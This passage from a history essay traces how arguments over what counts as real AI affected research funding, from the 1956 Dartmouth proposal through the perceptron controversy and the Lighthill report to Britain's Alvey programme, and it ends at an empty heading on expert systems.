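# How disputes over what counts as real AI have shaped research funding and safety priorities

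## What people dispute when they ask whether something is really AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what people ordinarily attribute to intelligence, such as holding a conversation, planning a route or proving a theorem. John McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, defined the field he had named half a century earlier as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". That definition depends on which machines count as intelligent, and researchers have argued about this since the 1950s. Foundations, defence agencies, investors and legislators also use the label when they decide what to fund or restrict, so the dispute can, at least in principle, affect where money goes and how much attention people give to a machine's dangers.

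### The name and the first grant

In 1955 McCarthy was an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College. He had been editing a volume of papers with Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory. McCarthy wanted a title that would attract work on machine intelligence. According to the historian Pamela McCorduck, quoted in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* (2025), Shannon found such titles too flashy, and the book became *Automata Studies*. Most of the papers submitted dealt narrowly with the mathematics of automata, and McCarthy thought many of them pedestrian. He recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that when he had to name his next project he "wanted to nail the flag to the mast".

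That project was a summer workshop. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Shannon, Marvin Minsky of Harvard and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support ten people for two months. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The proposal listed seven topics, including programming a computer to use language, networks of artificial neurons, machines that improve themselves, and the role of randomness in creative thought. The four expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in a single summer.

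They asked for $13,500, nearly two thirds of it for salaries. The Rockefeller Archive Center's history of the Foundation's computing grants describes the officers' caution. Warren Weaver, who ran the natural sciences programme and knew applied mathematics well, gave the request restrained support and left the decision to Robert Morison, the director of biological and medical research. In November 1955 Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks. He told McCarthy that the field was "still difficult to grasp very clearly" and that the Foundation was willing to make "a modest gamble".

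The Dartmouth workshop was loosely organised. Grace Solomonoff, in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, reconstructed it from participants' notes and found that it ran for about eight weeks, with three to eight people at a typical session. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff, a young researcher from New York, stayed throughout. McCarthy asked the others about working on chess together, but Minsky was "very much against" it, several more were lukewarm, and no joint project came of it. Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, grants that the meeting produced none of the promised advances, but argues that it separated the new field from its neighbours and fixed its main concerns.

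Of the neighbouring fields, McCarthy most wanted to distance his own from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded in the 1940s. Its central idea was feedback, in which a device senses the result of its action and corrects itself, as a thermostat does. In a review of the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy wrote that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly "to escape association with" cybernetics. He considered its concentration on analog feedback misguided, and he did not want either to accept Wiener as a guru or to have to argue with him. Wiener and his circle also thought mostly in terms of building special machines, whereas McCarthy's group came to see intelligence as something to program into a general-purpose digital computer.

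The name "artificial intelligence" separated the field from cybernetics well before the work did. The Dartmouth proposal listed neuron nets, a cybernetic interest, third among its topics, and two prominent cyberneticians, Ross Ashby and Warren McCulloch, led or joined discussions at the Dartmouth workshop. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who brought one of the few working programs, disliked the new term and went on calling their work "complex information processing" for years. In a 2018 essay quoted in *On AI vs/as cybernetics*, the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan noted the odd result that Wiener's agenda of statistics, pattern recognition and control had come to dominate "under the banner of McCarthy's terminology".

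### Method, capability and understanding

A person who says that a system is not "real AI" may be objecting to its method, its limited abilities, or its lack of understanding. These objections are distinct, though people switch between them in a single conversation, often without noticing. For example, a program that uses a method its critics reject can beat every human at a task without understanding anything.

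The oldest dispute about method is between symbolic AI and connectionism. In symbolic AI, people write programs using explicit symbols, rules and logical search. The standard early example is the Logic Theorist, written by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw, which looked for proofs in formal logic by rearranging strings of symbols. Trying every rearrangement would have taken far too long, so the program used rules of thumb to choose which ones to try. A reader can in principle follow each step of such a program and find the rule behind it.

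Connectionism trains networks of simple units, called neural networks, on examples. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and passes on a result, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network gives good answers. Nobody writes the rules the network follows, and it can be very hard to work out afterwards what they are. Minsky had built a learning machine of this sort before Dartmouth and turned to symbols after it. Many people blamed lost grants on a later dispute about method, over what one simple network, the perceptron, could learn.

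Machine learning is the wider practice of having programs improve from data or experience, and it includes neural networks and many statistical techniques not inspired by the brain. Arthur Samuel of IBM tried several ways of training a program to play checkers and eventually produced one that played better than he did. Many machine learning specialists have never thought of themselves as doing AI in the original sense, though the companies and institutions that use their work generally market it as AI.

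A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Its methods therefore belong to connectionism and machine learning. The common remark that an LLM "only predicts the next word" is a fairly accurate description of the first stage of its training, but it does not show how much the model can do or whether it understands. Finding out what the model can do requires testing, and testing may not be enough to settle whether it understands.

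The British mathematician Alan Turing tried to isolate the question of capability. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with "Can machines think?" but soon replaces that question with a game, because answering it from the normal use of "machine" and "think" would require an opinion poll, which Turing thought absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

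Turing's game replaces a dispute about a word with a comparison of error rates, using the human impostor as the baseline. Turing did not offer it as a definition of thinking, and he allowed that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would fail the game. A mailing list that McCarthy circulated after the Dartmouth workshop set a similar standard without a game. It also considered only conduct, since the aim was to make a machine behave in ways people would call "intelligent if a human were so behaving".

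The most ambitious capability claim is now that a system is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that its abilities are as broad as a human's. There is no agreed test for AGI, and the companies pursuing it define it differently.

The best-known treatment of whether computers can understand is the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which separates two claims. Weak AI holds that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance by making hypotheses precise enough to test. Strong AI holds that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that the program explains how people understand them. Searle objected only to strong AI. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying,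 the program would answer that he didn't eat it, although the story never says so.

In his counter-argument, Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of writing in Chinese, a language he does not know, and a rulebook in English. When he receives Chinese characters, he follows the rules, which identify characters by shape alone, to choose which ones to hand back. Without his knowing it, the batches are a story and some questions, and the characters he hands back are the answers. Even if the rules are so good that his answers match a native speaker's, he still does not understand a word of Chinese. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs its program, so Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

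Searle gave the most attention to the systems reply, which came from Berkeley, his own university. It holds that the man in the room is only a part, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. A defender can insist that the man now contains a second system that does understand. Searle objected that the only reason to believe in this second system is that it gives the right answers, and the two sides disagree about whether right answers are enough. That seems a fair description of the deadlock, but Searle's own position has a similar problem. His confidence that nothing in the room understands rests on what the man would notice, and the systems reply denies that this settles the question.

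For funding and safety, the most important part of Searle's argument is his concession that the room answers as well as a native speaker. The argument therefore sets no limit on what a program can do, and a person could accept all of it and still expect computers to outperform people at everything. McCarthy raised the same point against another philosophical critic in his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that he could not tell whether the critic thought programs must remain worse than humans at any particular activity. Many writers now use "strong AI" for a system with human-level abilities, but Searle's argument was never about capability.

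### The AI effect

People tend to stop calling a technique AI once it works and is familiar. Chess is an example of this tendency, known as the AI effect. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might tell its opponent that it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalls finding this far-fetched even then. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions. Few people concluded that a machine had become intelligent, and many decided that chess needed less intelligence than they had supposed.

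The computer scientist Larry Tesler stated the general rule around 1970. People usually quote it as a remark about AI, but in his *CV* Tesler gives his actual words as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was describing people who define humanity by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who must therefore stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine or an animal turns out to have it.

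*Reframing the "AI Effect"* argues, more charitably, that people learned from Deep Blue that chess did not require general intelligence after all. Hofstadter's prediction supports this, because he had linked chess to general intelligence before Deep Blue's success disproved the link. Dropping a test that turns out to be bad is good practice. A critic who never names a test beforehand and finds each success unimpressive afterwards looks more like someone moving the goalposts. McCarthy objected to the method. He complained that computer chess had chased victories and neglected what chess might teach about thinking, and compared it to a genetics devoted to breeding fruit flies for races. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes a forum participant, Anthony Cozzie, who judged the result instead and retorted that search is simply the most efficient way to play chess on a conventional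 computer.

McCorduck noticed that successful AI systems get absorbed into other fields, which leaves AI researchers with the unsolved problems. This could affect budgets, because a funder who looks only at work still called AI would see a record of failure, no matter how much useful software the same laboratories had produced.

### Three questions about cause

It is harder to establish whether budgets have responded to such verdicts. Showing that a classification moved resources requires evidence that money or attention moved, that the people who moved it gave the classification as their reason, and that it would not have moved anyway.

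Dartmouth shows how much the answers can differ. The Rockefeller Foundation did give money, $7,500, but the reason Morison gave had little to do with McCarthy's term "artificial intelligence". In the passage of his letter that the Rockefeller Archive Center quotes, he calls the field "mathematical models for thought" and explains that the grant was small because the subject was new and hard to grasp. Nothing in the passage suggests that the name affected the amount. As for whether the money would have come anyway, the Foundation clearly did not need the new name to support neighbouring research, since it had already paid for a giant calculating machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1930s and Wiener's work on feedback in the 1940s.

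In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy credits the name "artificial intelligence" with the welcome he and Minsky got at MIT in 1958, when their proposal for an AI laboratory met with enthusiasm "rather than with a blank stare". He was recalling this almost thirty years later, in a memoir that also gives the Rockefeller request as $15,000. McCarthy knew that such recollections are weak evidence. He advised historians to find old proposals and the memoranda in which agencies justified their grants, because those record what the funders thought they were doing.

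He attributed the much larger sums that followed to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) and to J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran its computing office, and gave the name no role. The US Defense Department had set up ARPA with new money just as his group was ready to ask for some, and Licklider scarcely consulted the scientific establishment. He added that European researchers in the same field long lived on "crumbs left by the more established sciences". If he was right, the difference in funding came from who controlled the money, since the subject was the same on both sides of the Atlantic.

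## How verdicts on AI moved research grants, 1956 to 1982

McCarthy's view that funding depended on who controlled the money fits ARPA's first decade. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a column for *Communications of the ACM*, the historian Thomas Haigh describes an agency that backed well-connected groups without formal competitive review and did not ask them to promise particular results. Licklider, who had been on the MIT faculty before he joined ARPA, sent MIT a great deal of ARPA money, then went back to run Project MAC, an ARPA-funded project that included Minsky's AI group. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford.

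The sociologist James Fleck, quoted in Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), estimated that ARPA provided about 75 per cent of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. Because so few people decided how to spend this money, their opinion of which research was promising could matter a great deal, and the researchers they backed favoured symbolic AI. Computers were also so expensive that groups without ARPA's support found it hard to compete.

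Newell and Simon had made large promises for symbolic AI. According to an essay in Technology's Stories, the mathematician Richard Bellman called their predictions "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". They replied that they had a duty to alert people to developments only a decade away. According to the essay, such promises won over the newly formed ARPA.

The National Academies, in *Funding a Revolution* (1999), state that controversy over AI has affected both its funding and the aims of its research programmes. The two best-known examples are the American dispute over the perceptron and the British report on AI by James Lighthill.

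### The perceptron and the Navy

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, wanted a machine that learned from examples. The Office of Naval Research (ONR), a military funder separate from ARPA that gave much smaller grants, paid for his work. His Mark 1 perceptron had a "retina" of 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. Fixed wires, mostly placed at random, ran from the sensors to the association units, each of which could receive signals from up to 40 sensors. The machine learned only by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections from the association units to the response units, using small motors.

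A response unit multiplied each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, added up the results, and fired if the total reached a threshold. When the answer was wrong, a training procedure changed the weights. Rosenblatt showed that if any setting of the weights could do a task, the procedure would find one in a finite number of steps. Minsky did not believe this at first but later agreed.

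ONR announced the project at a press event in Washington in July 1958. The Mark 1 did not exist yet, so Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM computer. The simulation learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of its field and got 97 out of 100 right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt told reporters that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. He afterwards compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but Marshall Yovits, who managed the grant at ONR, told Olazaran that both ONR and Cornell had welcomed the publicity. Yovits said a government agency needed press releases to keep its public support.

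Rosenblatt's overselling, which popular histories often blame for the loss of funding that followed, seems at best a partial explanation, since symbolic researchers oversold too. Simon wrote in 1960 that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations, and ARPA's support for his field grew. Rosenblatt was also quite open with other scientists about what his machine could not do. His 1962 book lists fifteen unsolved problems. A simple perceptron judged two figures to be alike if they covered much the same part of the retina, so one that had learned to recognise a square on the left would not recognise the same square on the right. He thought separating a figure from its background was among the "most baffling impediments" he faced.

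### What one threshold unit cannot do

The standard illustration of the perceptron's limits is exclusive-or, a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that gives 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. A single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ on its two inputs and a threshold t gives 1 when the weighted sum of the inputs is at least t. For the unit to compute exclusive-or, its weights must meet a condition for each of the four possible pairs of inputs.

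| First input | Second input | Output wanted | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2t. Since t is greater than zero, the sum of the weights must exceed t, but the last row requires it to be less than t. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any. The function "and", which gives 1 only when both inputs are on, does have a solution, such as weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5.

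Adding one hidden unit between the inputs and the output solves the exclusive-or problem. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on, and it then sends a signal of −2 to the output unit. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and a weight of 1 on each direct input. When one input is on, the output unit's total is 1, so it fires. When both are on, its total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it does not fire.

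Researchers knew all this well before Minsky published his book against perceptrons. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to explain the limits of single-layer networks and pointed out that networks with more layers could overcome them. But nobody had a general rule for training the extra layers.

Minsky wrote the book, *Perceptrons* (1969), with Seymour Papert, a South African mathematician who joined him at MIT in 1963. Their theorems went beyond exclusive-or, which Rosenblatt's machine could already handle if one of its association units received both inputs. Minsky and Papert asked how much of the retina each association unit would have to be connected to as the tasks and the retina grew. They thought a perceptron was interesting only if it could combine many small, local observations into a judgement about the whole picture.

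They proved that detecting parity, which is whether the number of active sensors is odd or even, requires at least one association unit wired to the entire retina. Exclusive-or is parity for two inputs. To detect parity, the Mark 1 would have needed a unit wired to all 400 sensors, ten times the maximum. They also studied connectedness, which is whether all the active points belong to one object. The number of points that a unit must be wired to for this task grows without limit as the retina gets larger, and reaches many hundreds on a 100 by 100 grid.

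Minsky and Papert gave a simple version of their proof that perceptrons cannot tell whether a figure is connected, for the case where each unit sees only a small circular patch. The proof uses a long figure in two pieces, with ends so far apart that no unit sees both. Redrawing either end joins the pieces, but redrawing both leaves the figure in two pieces. To get the single changes right, the perceptron's total must rise past the threshold when either end is redrawn. Since no unit sees both ends, the two increases add together when both are redrawn, so the total is higher still and the perceptron wrongly reports a connected figure. This is the same contradiction as in exclusive-or, with the two ends in place of the two inputs.

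They added that an ordinary computer program could test connectedness using very little memory, so the networks compared poorly with symbolic AI's preferred machine. They proved much less about networks with several adjustable layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception. Block also complained that a perceptron with one adjustable layer was "not at all what a Perceptron enthusiast would consider a typical Perceptron". Both points are fair, and the first is a good answer to anyone who took parity as a test of a brain model. It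 is less useful to someone deciding whether to fund a bigger machine, because Block still had no method for training the more complicated networks he preferred.

### Who stopped paying for neural networks

Minsky and Papert wanted to affect funding. Papert wrote in 1988 that they were driven partly by seeing "funding and research energy" go to misleading uses of connectionist methods. Minsky recalled that by 1965 neural network researchers were seeking money for bigger machines even though the work "didn't seem to be going anywhere". In 1981 he told an interviewer that there had been thousands of papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those".

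The dates do not support him, because two of the three main American neural network groups had already left the field by 1969. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had tried to train networks with several adjustable layers. Widrow told Olazaran, roughly, "We tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded." Around 1965 he turned to adaptive antennas and signal filters, where a learning rule from his neural network research was giving good results. At Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a separate organisation, Charles Rosen's group ran out of money for neural networks in 1966 and took up a symbolic robotics project.

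Only Rosenblatt was still trying, and he had already lost the argument with his funders. Marvin Denicoff, who was at ONR throughout the period, was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before the Minsky and Papert book came". He said ONR's grants were around $40,000 or $50,000, whereas ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff thought Rosenblatt had not attracted money on that scale because he was not offering a large practical benefit. Yovits's reasons were that ONR rarely supported big projects, that interest in neural networks was fading, and that a large perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the time.

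Neither official cited a theorem, and neither said that Rosenblatt's machine was not intelligent enough to deserve support. But they were speaking more than twenty years later, when neural networks were popular again and the decision not to fund them looked worse. Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, gave another account soon after Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident in 1971. He said that Rosenblatt had held grants worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's figures. He also called Rosenblatt "a victim of the Mansfield amendment", a provision in the Pentagon's 1970 budget that limited military support to research with direct military relevance. Rosenblatt was also working on memory in rats and on the detection of planets, so O'Brien may have been counting grants unrelated to perceptrons.

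The best evidence that a verdict on perceptrons influenced a funder comes from SRI. Rosen recalled that he and his colleagues took a year and a half to two years to sell ARPA their mobile robot, later named Shakey, partly because some of the people they had to persuade "didn't like perceptrons". The team had hired one of Minsky's former students, Bertram Raphael, to teach them LISP, the programming language that most symbolic researchers used. After much the same team had changed its method, ARPA supported the robot for six or seven years. Rosen believed that their supporter in the Defense Department was also motivated by the idea of a robot that could work as a mechanical spy.

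Olazaran's *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) disputes the usual account, in which Minsky and Papert proved that neural networks could not work and researchers had to give them up. It attributes this account to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own system for allocating resources. ARPA began building up a few symbolic AI centres in the early 1960s, and their researchers had access to computers that others lacked. The SRI group got no computer for simulations until 1964. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, the main early collection of AI papers, because they considered progress on them "barely discernible".

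Olazaran makes a strong case that institutions turned a result about simple perceptrons into a rejection of a whole approach. He is less convincing when he treats the technical evidence as having no influence of its own. He assumes that scientists can always go on disputing evidence, so something social must end every controversy. But his own interviews support a simpler explanation for part of what happened. Widrow and the SRI researchers said they left because they were stuck, and they had been working on how to train several layers, the problem Minsky and Papert expected to remain unsolved.

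ONR was Rosenblatt's main backer and possibly his only one, so there may have been no ARPA grant to take away. ARPA's preference for symbolic AI probably denied neural networks a rich funder when ONR, a smaller one, lost interest. It is uncertain whether ARPA's money would have made a difference. Researchers did learn to train multilayer networks, and the field revived in the 1980s, so Minsky and Papert's intuition was wrong. But Denicoff warned against assuming that more money would have made this happen sooner, and computers in the 1960s were very slow. Papert later remarked in *One AI or Many?* that the standard history gave him a role in a romantic story with "fairytale resonances".

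### The Lighthill report

An official inquiry could cut off funding much more abruptly than a dispute at conferences could. Machine translation had received US military funding early on. In 1966 ALPAC, a panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency, issued a damning report on the field's progress, and American funding for it largely stopped. ALPAC had judged only one application, but in 1973 a British report questioned whether AI was a coherent subject at all.

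The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university research, was receiving a growing number of applications under the heading of AI from engineers, mathematicians and biologists. The largest centre, at Edinburgh, also wanted a DEC-10, an expensive computer that most American AI researchers used. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted an independent view from outside the field. He chose James Lighthill, Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge and an authority on fluid dynamics. Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting, and finished in 1972. The council published his survey the next year with comments by four other scientists. The collection, by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), is usually called the *Lighthill Report*.

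Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose. Category A was advanced automation, which aimed to replace people with machines for specific purposes such as reading handwriting, assembling products or guiding missiles. Category C was computer-based study of the central nervous system, in which biologists and psychologists build models and compare them with experimental data. He thought both had clear aims and had made respectable progress, though often less than expected. A was closely related to computer science and control engineering, and C to neurobiology and psychology, so a council could fund them separately unless something joined them.

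Category B was meant to connect the other two. The letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots", the main activity Lighthill put there. Researchers argued that general lessons from robots would help with both practical automation and theories of the brain. Lighthill judged that progress had been even more disappointing in this category than elsewhere, and that nobody had established good reasons for doing the work. One obstacle he identified across the field was the combinatorial explosion. A program that searches for a proof or a plan faces several choices at each step, so the number of possibilities multiplies with every step and soon outgrows any gain from a faster computer. He praised a program by Terry Winograd that could discuss a simulated world of blocks in ordinary English, but remarked that "one swallow does not make a summer".

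The weak point is the definition of category B. Lighthill defined a robot as a device that mimics human functions without trying to replace people in any useful activity. Any robot that did something useful would therefore belong to A, and any that explained something about the brain could go to C. He also put programs that inferred chemical structures from measurements in A, though McCarthy regarded one of the best known, DENDRAL, as distinctively AI work. This is close to the AI effect, and a council's grants depended on where the successes were counted.

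In a December 1973 draft review of the *Lighthill Report*, McCarthy objected that Lighthill's classification left no room for the central idea of AI, that the mechanisms of intelligent behaviour can be studied in their own right, apart from applications and living things. He also complained that Lighthill neither argued for the classification nor hinted that anyone might disagree with it. If research on robots has scientific problems of its own, a poor record in industry or biology is not enough reason to abandon it, although it may affect how much money the work should get. But a funder can drop the research once better means appear if it is only a means to other ends.

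McCarthy thought Lighthill exaggerated the lack of useful results, but he conceded that AI's practical contributions had been "peripheral to the central ideas and problems of AI". Ideas from LISP had spread into other programming languages, for instance, but other people could have invented them without AI in mind. The case for category B therefore had to rest on its scientific interest, and the council had to decide how much to pay for a young science that had yet to produce results outside its own field.

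The council published comments by four scientists. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh, accepted much of the argument but thought Lighthill focused too much on the brain's hardware and too little on its software. He thought AI's main scientific value was that it made people state theories of thought precisely enough to test.

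Donald Michie, who led the most prominent group at Edinburgh, had the most to lose. He complained for years that Lighthill was unqualified and hasty and had not consulted enough AI experts, especially abroad. But the map Lighthill used to condemn his work looks very much like one Michie had drawn in 1964, in a survey of British computing for the same council. Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with advanced computer science and automation at one end, computer-based research on the central nervous system at the other, and a bridge with a question mark on it between them. In *What is science for?*, a study based on both men's papers, Agar (2020) finds the two maps so alike that Lighthill must have taken his from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

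Michie had put "machine intelligence" inside the automation end, near the bridge, while Lighthill used the same map but put robots on the bridge itself. This small shift supported a different decision because it moved Michie's kind of work from a category Lighthill approved of to the one he thought the council had little reason to support.

### What happened at Edinburgh

Agar found that the report was less independent than it appeared, because the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. Haigh writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Lighthill did not necessarily write what he was told, though. Agar traces his criticism to his lifelong principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. In the early 1950s, Lighthill had delayed a paper on the noise made by air flows by sixteen months so that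 he could rewrite it for engine designers. On this view, category B lacked the practical problems that kept category A's research disciplined. Agar notes, however, that Michie did have industrial aims and had helped to start a company to sell his department's software. He leaves open whether Lighthill overlooked this or chose to disregard it.

Fleck, whom Agar quotes, described how the Edinburgh AI groups' concentration of talent, heavy publicity and preference for research over teaching made other departments hostile to them. Relations inside the groups were also bad. Lighthill later blamed these difficulties for the departures of Longuet-Higgins and the psychologist Richard Gregory. Gregory was already at Bristol when Lighthill was collecting opinions, so Lighthill's report cannot have caused his departure.

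American researchers tried to help. In May 1973 Nils Nilsson of SRI and ten colleagues wrote to Flowers, and Rosen wrote separately a few weeks later. The BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution between Lighthill and Michie, Gregory and McCarthy. None of this restored the field's standing in Britain. The introduction to the online edition of the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and the council that lasted almost a decade, until a 1982 review led to new funding for "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

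That introduction also notes that AI research continued in the meantime, but it gives no totals for the grants. In 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer examined British AI research again and recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill responded that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh "to flourish", because the university had reorganised the work and sidelined Michie. Michie accepted early retirement that year. Lighthill had every reason to put it this way, and Michie would certainly have disagreed, but both men's accounts suggest that Michie and his programme lost much more than AI research as a whole did.

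The *Lighthill Report* is much better evidence than the perceptron dispute that a classification can serve as a reason for a funding decision. Lighthill set out his categories for a funding council, gave reasons for doubting one of them, and proposed that the council act accordingly. It is harder to say whether his scheme changed the result. The council seems to have had doubts about Edinburgh before it approached him, and the quarrels there would have made trouble for Michie in any case. A milder report might have left Michie with more money, but it probably would not have got him the American computer or resolved the discontent at his university.

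### Was there a first AI winter?

Haigh looked for signs that the field shrank during the "AI winter", a period of reduced money and interest said to have run from about 1974 to 1980, and did not find them. In the usual story, Lighthill's report wrecked British AI and prompted American funders to ask harder questions, which brought on the winter. Haigh thinks this story owes more to online summaries than to scholarly history.

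His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the special interest group for AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society for computing researchers. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978, after what should have been the worst years of the winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and American researchers founded a national association for the field in 1979. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books through the 1970s, after its growth had stalled in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age.

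These figures are good evidence against a general collapse of interest, but they do not measure grants. Joining a special interest group costs little, and a student could do it while a nearby laboratory was losing half its budget. Haigh accepts that the few famous laboratories may have suffered. Their researchers were also the most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches, which would explain why people in the field remember a winter that most of them may hardly have noticed at the time.

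American law is a more likely cause of those laboratories' trouble than Lighthill's report. Haigh dates the change to 1973, when Congress barred ARPA from funding work without a direct link to military needs. Olazaran puts the Mansfield amendment three years earlier, in the 1970 budget, and finds that growth in American science funding had already slowed from about 1965. If Olazaran's date is right, the pressure for military relevance began before Lighthill wrote his report. Olazaran links that report to the 1970s cuts in robotics, including the end of ARPA's support for Shakey, but he gives no letter or memorandum in which an ARPA official cites it. The demand for military relevance also applied to physics and chemistry, which nobody had accused of being empty, so an AI laboratory could lose ARPA money without anyone at the agency changing their mind about whether machines could think.

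## AI research under other names, and the return of the label

In 1981, eight years after Lighthill's report, British AI researchers were still feeling its effects, but they now had a reason to ask for government money again. That October, Japan's trade ministry invited foreign observers to Tokyo for the launch of the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build a new kind of computer around AI. The British delegation came home worried. In 1983 the British government approved the Alvey programme, a £350 million collaboration between companies and universities, named after John Alvey, the British Telecom executive who led the inquiry behind it.

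### Britain's substitute for "AI"

The Alvey programme funded AI research under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems", or IKBS. Georghiou (2018), in *To every thing there is a season*, calls this "a deliberately coined synonym for AI". He says a group of leading AI academics came up with the name to keep Lighthill's verdict from tainting the new work and to avoid "expert systems", a looser label then in use. Georghiou spent seven years evaluating Alvey, so he is a good witness to what its participants believed, although he was writing 35 years after it began. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, agrees that the avoidance of "AI" was deliberate, but attributes it to Alvey's officials and their academic advisers from outside AI.

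Michie may have been closer to the new term than this suggests. In a thesis on how the government came to approve Alvey, Keliher writes that Michie and Robert Kowalski of Imperial College lobbied the research council for a special IKBS programme in 1981, though Keliher may be applying the later name to their proposal. Either way, leading AI researchers were asking for funding before the Tokyo conference.

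The new name probably won them little. According to Keliher, IKBS was widely accepted as another name for AI, so it is unlikely to have fooled those who set the budget. He traces the national programme largely to a dispute over microchips. In September 1981 the research council's engineering board planned to cut microelectronics research by 25 per cent over five years. Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC and David Thomas of the council's Rutherford Appleton Laboratory decided that the best defence was to propose something much bigger. In January 1982 a workshop that Clarke chaired recommended spending £250 million over five years, with IKBS as the single focus. Even so, its proposed budget gave £60 million to IKBS research and demonstrations, and £110 million to microchips and the tools for designing them.

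Alvey's committee raised the total to £352 million but cut IKBS research from £30 million to £26 million. The committee had added its only academic member as an afterthought, and Keliher reports that some of the most powerful people involved strongly opposed IKBS. IKBS eventually received about 13 per cent of the money, nearly twice the share the committee had proposed. This seems to have happened because AI researchers sent in good proposals on time while the big electronics companies were slow, and the programme's directors had to spend their money or lose it. The research council had also drawn up plans for its own AI programme in 1981, and might have gone ahead with them if the government had turned Alvey down.

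The name may have had more effect on which kinds of AI got funding. Michie argued that researchers could justify planning and search as operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations efficiently, and logic programming without appealing to AI, but that machine learning was harder to justify in these ways. Georghiou's list of IKBS topics supports him, since it includes knowledge-based systems, vision, speech and language, and logic programming, but not machine learning.

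### Expert systems

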